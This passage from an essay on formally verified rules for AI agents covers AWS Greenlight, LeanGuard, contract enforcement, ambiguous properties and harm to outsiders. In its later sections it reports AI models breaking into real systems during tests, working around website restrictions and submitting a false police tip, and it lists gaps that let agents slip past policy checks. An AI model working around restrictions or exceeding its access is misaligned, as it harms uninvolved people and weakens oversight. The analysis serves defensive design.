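According to Dickson, Greenlight searches through possible sequences of tool calls before the rules take effect and looks for permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Millward (2026), in *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*, also describes checks for risky combinations of access. At Alice's company, one permission might let the agent add firms to the approved list while another lets it pay approved suppliers. Each permission is reasonable for somebody to have, but an agent with both could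 add any firm to the list and then pay it.

Previewing a proposed rule against recorded calls is a simple and valuable addition. If the company proposed a monthly limit of 5,000 euros, it could discover that the limit would have blocked three genuine payments to Acme in October. Rules that the model drafts from past calls risk being too permissive. If the company has been paying split invoices for a year without noticing, they will look like normal business.

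AWS describes automated reasoning as a way to prove or disprove statements with 100% certainty, according to Wheatley (2026), in *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*. That certainty applies to the formulas that the solver analyses. Dickson lists several limits that AWS's documentation sets out:

- The analysis assumes that tools correctly report what they did. If an identity check wrongly returns "verified", the proof doesn't cover the mistake.
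- A rule about one spelling of a value doesn't cover other spellings, so a ban on "Brill Ltd" might not stop a payment to "Brill Limited".
- The permission check covers the gateway that the customer names. It doesn't confirm that the agent is unable to reach another one.
- Some questions have no conclusive answer.

Dickson argues more broadly that mathematics can show that a set of rules is consistent but not that it is right. Another analyst, Shashi Bellamkonda, notes in the same article that the security, legal, communications and finance departments first have to agree on the rules. Finance can set a maximum refund, but a person has to interpret an instruction to use good judgement with an upset customer.

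### Who checks the property?

One objection to all of these tools is that they only move the problem. The solver can compare Alice's policy with a limit of 5,000 euros a month, but the limit may be wrong. The company could try to prove that the limit follows from a broader aim, such as avoiding serious losses. It would then have to define a serious loss formally, and that definition could be wrong too.

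Every proof needs a formal statement of what to prove, so no proof can end this regress. The company can instead stop at a statement that people can judge for themselves. AWS similarly argues that policies must be easier to reason about than the agent's behaviour. A property can be even easier to reason about than a policy. LeanGuard's policies for three businesses take up 583 lines of Lean, whereas the property "no supplier receives more than 5,000 euros a month" is one line.

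Counterexamples help even more, because they let people judge a specific business decision instead of the policy's logic. Alice may not be able to read the policy, but she can say whether the agent should pay Brill another 900 euros when it has already paid Brill 4,500 this month.

Comparing the policy with a separately written property also catches mistakes in either one. If the policy limits each call when it should limit each invoice, checking it against a correct property about invoices will reveal the error. The check misses an error that appears in both, which is more likely when the same language model drafts them from the same handbook, since it may misread the text the same way twice.

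The most serious limit of this reply is that a solver can only find violations of properties that someone has stated. If nobody thinks of suppliers with two company names, the solver won't produce a counterexample involving them, and the company may then be more confident in the policy than it should be.

A short property can also contain ambiguous words. The result of checking "no supplier receives more than 5,000 euros" depends on whether two firms with the same owner count as one supplier, and on whether the total includes payments that the bank hasn't confirmed. Alice could approve the property without noticing either ambiguity.

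A property can also be too strict. Sistla and colleagues describe a user who wants an agent to read a confidential inventory for local checks and to upload harmless status reports. An invariant that bans network access after the agent reads a sensitive file would prevent it from uploading a report after a check, so a policy proved to satisfy that invariant would not suit this user.

A policy that refuses every call satisfies every property of the form "this never happens". The company therefore also needs examples of calls that the policy must allow, such as the ordinary Acme payment. In LeanGuard's tests, the read-only policy stopped most attacks but also stopped most useful work.

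Finally, people get tired. Bellamkonda points out that reviewers who approve every action eventually miss things, and the same is likely to happen with counterexamples. Alice will probably consider three carefully and skim the next forty. The company should therefore have her concentrate on a few properties about serious losses and leave small losses to testing.

### A trip whose dates don't match

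Contracts between two parties have the same problem, and automatic payment makes it more expensive. The goal of the travel contract is three booked nights and a granted visa. Suppose the consulate grants a visa that begins the day after the third night. The trip is useless, but the goal holds, because it doesn't require the visa to cover the hotel dates. The agency's agent can prove the goal and collect the fee. It could also book each night in a different city, as long as every hotel has a rating of at least 7 and the total stays within budget.

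Ciliberto and colleagues accept that enforcing a contract can't fix an agreement that is wrong. Before signing, both sides have to agree that the clauses express the protection they intend. The researchers expect reviewed templates to make this easier, because bookings and payments recur. A travel template could require the visa to cover every booked night, so each family wouldn't have to think of it. But a mistake in a popular template would affect everyone who used it.

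Some requirements, such as whether a hotel suits a family, are hard to express as a formula. The contract leaves this to the AI expert, whose rating both sides treat as the truth. This makes the clause enforceable, but the family is relying on the model's judgment. If misleading photos lead the model to give a bad hotel an 8, the hotel still satisfies the clause.

The family could add more clauses, but could never list everything. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019), which Ciliberto and colleagues cite, compares the instructions people give AI systems with what economists call incomplete contracts. Parties leave gaps in contracts because they can't foresee every event, because describing every event would cost too much, or because nobody could later verify what happened. Human contracts work anyway because laws, courts and shared customs fill the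 gaps. A worker who agrees to move boxes across a room understands that she shouldn't knock over a vase on the way, even if nobody mentioned the vase, but a robot rewarded only for moving boxes doesn't understand this.

If a family hired an agency to arrange a trip and a visa, a court might well decide that they were entitled to a visa for that trip. The Airlock applies only the formula, so the family can't withhold the fee by pointing out that everybody obviously meant this. The advantage of this strictness is that the agency can't lose its fee to a client who invents an objection.

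The two sides could change the contract to hold the fee for a week, during which either could take a dispute to an agreed arbitrator. This would protect the family against gaps in the goal, but the agency would again face a client who can delay payment. The parties might prefer the simpler contract for a 300-euro fee and accept the occasional bad result, but allowing human interpretation is probably worth the delay when the sum is large or the action is irreversible.

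### Wrong rules and unenforced rules

When an agent does something nobody wanted, the fix depends on whether the policy allowed the action. An investigator can find out by evaluating the policy on the call, using the facts at the time. The company needs better rules if the policy permits the call, and better enforcement if the policy forbids it.

Reports from 2026 include examples of unenforced restrictions. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The intended restriction, that a test shouldn't reach real systems, was sensible. No formal analysis of that rule would have prevented the break-ins, because the barrier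 meant to enforce it was missing. The UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident.

In October, Anthropic reported that Claude models had also taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In most cases the model met a restriction and worked around it. Such cases can fall between the two categories. If the software blocks one route to a website but leaves another open, it may have enforced its formal policy perfectly. The failure is then one of adequacy, because a policy about one route didn't provide the intended protection. NVIDIA's prover looks for this type of weakness when it searches for ways around a ban on writing.

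In one case in Anthropic's report, a model submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anyone can send messages through a public form like this, so a policy that let the agent submit web forms would have allowed the tip. Preventing it would have required a narrower policy, such as one that limits the agent to a list of sites or to copies made for testing.

### People outside the agreement

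Neither the Philadelphia police nor anyone a false tip might have named had agreed to take part in a test. A policy or contract protects the interests its writers put into it, and people outside the agreement usually have no chance to add theirs.

The travel contract also affects businesses that aren't party to it. Hotel Belvedere, which the AI expert rated 5, has no right under the contract to see the rating or correct a mistake. If many families used the same template and the same model, the hotel could lose much of its business because of one wrong rating, even though no contract was violated.

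Reliable enforcement can even make a harmful agreement more harmful. Suppose Acme and Brill sign a contract not to sell below an agreed price, and each lets its sales agent act only with proofs of compliance. Price-fixing schemes often collapse because members secretly undercut each other and no court will enforce the deal. A system that neither company could bypass would remove this weakness by enforcing the contract exactly as they specified, and their customers would pay higher prices.

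Outsiders therefore need someone who can impose conditions on the parties. The bank could refuse to connect its payment tool to any contract that lacks certain clauses, and a regulator could require clauses by law. Lenders already follow such rules. LoanLogics, which audits mortgages and plans to use Greenlight, has to check its agents against thousands of policies that lenders receive from government agencies, investors and banks. An agent can prove that a loan complies with all those policies, but this protects the borrower only from problems the agencies foresaw, and only if someone translated their rules correctly.
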